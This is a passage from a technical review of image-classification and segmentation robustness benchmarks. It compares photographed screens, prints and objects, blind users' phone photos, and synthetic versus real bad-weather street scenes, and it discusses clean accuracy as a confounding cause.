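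$$250\times 64\times\left(\frac{16}{5}\right)^2\approx 164{,}000 ,$$

or more than seventeen doublings. No scene can look right at both ends of such a range, so many of the photographs must be almost black or almost white. Ordinary photographs vary much less. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports ISO values from 200 to 12,800 in the validation half of ImageNet-ES, compared with 50 to 3,200 in a collection of photographs from Flickr.

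Other effects of the camera settings are largely missing. In ordinary photography, a slow shutter blurs anything that moves, and a wide aperture blurs anything nearer or farther than the subject. A still picture on a flat screen has neither movement nor depth, so these photographs reveal little of the benefit of a method that helps mainly with blur.

A standard ResNet-50 was less accurate on photographs taken with automatic exposure (32.2%) than on the average manual setting (50.2%), even though most everyday photographs use automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues attribute this to automatic exposure being designed for human taste. But a bright screen in a dark room could also mislead a camera's light meter, and then the result would be weak evidence about ordinary scenes.

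### Prints and solid objects

A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, replaced the screen with prints, which reflect light rather than emit it. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. They photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions, producing 192,000 photographs. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes this as a more realistic test of ambient light than a screen. Under automatic exposure, the standard ResNet-50 reached 17.6% accuracy and the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 36.2%. The doubt about pretraining applies here too, since the second network is listed in the same way.

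The same work gives less encouraging results for adapting batch normalisation statistics at test time, which greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C. Under automatic exposure, adaptation raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the prints from 13.1% to 20.0% but lowered it on the screen photographs from 39.2% to 34.2%. It also lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the prints from 19.9% to 17.5%. These drops could be because the method works best when all the images share one corruption, and automatic exposure may choose different settings for different pictures.

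In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) showed that such scores depend strongly on how researchers photograph the prints. The team reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures at two sizes and photographed each size at two zoom levels, with the same camera and lights. The small prints had one dot per original pixel at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide was about two centimetres wide in print. The large prints were 13 centimetres wide. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over twelve network configurations.

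| Photographs of the 20 pictures | Automatic exposure | Average manual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 31.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 37.4 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 56.4 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 58.9 |
| Released ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Changing only the print size and zoom changed accuracy under automatic exposure by almost 34 points. A low score on photographed prints may therefore come from detail lost in printing and framing rather than from the lighting or camera settings the test is meant to vary. The released photographs were taken with a different camera and lights, so print size may not explain their even lower score.

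These choices also affected whether a method appeared to work. ImageNet-ES Diverse came with Lens, a method that picks the camera setting that makes a network most confident. Lens beat automatic exposure by 20.6 points on the released photographs of these 20 pictures, but did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four new versions. Gains measured on real photographs can thus be as specific to one test as gains on synthetic corruptions.

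Yuan and colleagues also photographed four solid objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, under three lighting conditions. Averaged over 288 manual settings, the standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 26.7%, and the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had 42.9%. Under automatic exposure, the scores were 50.0% and 66.7%, a difference equal to two of the twelve combinations of object and light. Accuracy also improved on screens and prints, but four objects are far too few to establish how large the gain is.

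### Photographs taken by blind people

Studio tests do not show how often each fault occurs in everyday use. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) provides one answer for blind people who take phone photographs to get help identifying what is in front of them. Its dataset, VizWiz-Classification, contains 8,900 such photographs covering 200 ImageNet categories. Crowdworkers had already labelled the quality problems in 7,147 of the photographs.

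| Quality problem | Photographs | Share of the labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 53% |
| Blur | 2,528 | 35% |
| Rotated view | 1,112 | 16% |
| Too bright | 320 | 4% |
| Too dark | 287 | 4% |
| Obstructed view | 169 | 2% |

A photograph can have more than one problem. The mix of problems is very different from the one in ImageNet-C, which doesn't include poor framing. The labels have no category for noise or compression, so we can't tell from them how common those faults are. But a method that helps with blur would be far more useful to these users than blur's weight in ImageNet-C suggests. Better robustness to corruptions wouldn't help when poor framing leaves the object out of view.

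Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 networks and found that they performed poorly on photographs with quality problems. Of these, 30 were standard networks, 10 were trained on more data and 60 used some robustness method. They compared each network's accuracy on photographs with and without problems and looked for networks above the general trend, as in measurements of effective robustness. Both sets of photographs came from the same source, which removes much of the difference between phone pictures and ImageNet. In the Flickr test, that difference couldn't be separated from the effect of blur.

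The clean and corrupted groups overlap, though. A photograph counts as clean if at least two of five crowdworkers found no flaws, and as corrupted if at least two named the same problem. The clean group has 3,949 photographs and the corrupted group 5,193, and at least 1,995 belong to both. This overlap makes the measured difference between the groups smaller than the difference between flawless and clearly flawed photographs.

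The content of the photographs also varies. Some categories have only four photographs and others more than a thousand, and 3,169 photographs show objects from more than one category. Bafghi and Gurari accept any of those categories as a correct answer. Comparing average accuracy across 100 different networks also mainly tests whether rankings agree. Testing whether gains carry over would require matched pairs of networks, preferably with separate results for the blurred photographs.

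### Street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow

The most direct comparison of synthetic and real weather comes from a different task, segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as road, car or pedestrian. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation networks that had all been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

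The synthetic test applied ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions at severity 3 to Cityscapes validation images. The real test used ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between each category's predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over categories.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across networks | Shared variation |
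|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the fifteen corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The correlation with ACDC was slightly higher when Agnihotri and colleagues used each network's worst score on any of the fifteen corruptions instead of its mean. Correlations were similar with other metrics, ranging from 0.782 to 0.858 for average accuracy per category and from 0.688 to 0.767 for accuracy over all pixels.

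The matched pairs show that a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The benchmark's fog ignores distance, which matters a great deal in street scenes. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it hardly simulates night. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to people.

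Agnihotri and colleagues list only 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) for Cityscapes, so these correlations are uncertain. If the 26 networks were independent, the 95% interval would be about zero to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The difference between snow and fog is still too large to dismiss easily.

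### Ordinary accuracy as a common cause

Agnihotri and colleagues do not control for performance on clean images. As with the accuracy drops on natural dataset shifts, the two scores may rise together simply because better networks do better on both tests.

The partial correlation shows how much this could matter. If $r_{SR}$ is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and $r_{SC}$ and $r_{RC}$ are their correlations with clean scores, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of clean performance is

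$$r_{SR\cdot C}=\frac{r_{SR}-r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}} .$$

If $r_{SR}=0.759$ and synthetic and real-world scores each have a correlation of 0.87 with clean performance, the partial correlation between them is about 0.01, so clean performance would explain almost all of the relationship. If those two correlations are 0.6 instead, the partial correlation is 0.62, and most of the relationship would remain.

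The actual values for these networks are unknown, but a larger benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which evaluates 76 segmentation models, reports some correlation between clean performance and the worst score under corruption on another dataset, ADE20K. Networks with transformer backbones handled corruptions significantly better than convolutional ones but were only slightly better on clean images. Clean performance therefore probably explains part of the 0.759, but not all of it.

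Even if a common cause explains why networks do well on both synthetic corruptions and real bad weather, the benchmark can still be used to choose the trained network that will do better in bad weather. But clean performance alone might have ranked the networks just as well. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. Their mean results support this for street scenes, though they note fog and night as exceptions.

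The study can't show whether a training method's gain transfers, because it compares networks with different architectures and backbones, not networks trained with and without a method such as AugMix. In the invented example of four networks, the correlation stayed at 0.91 even though the method didn't help on real photographs, so the study's correlation of 0.759 doesn't rule out a gain that fails to transfer. A direct test would train the same segmentation network on Cityscapes with and without AugMix, then compare the gain on synthetic fog and snow with the gain on the real fog and snow in ACDC.
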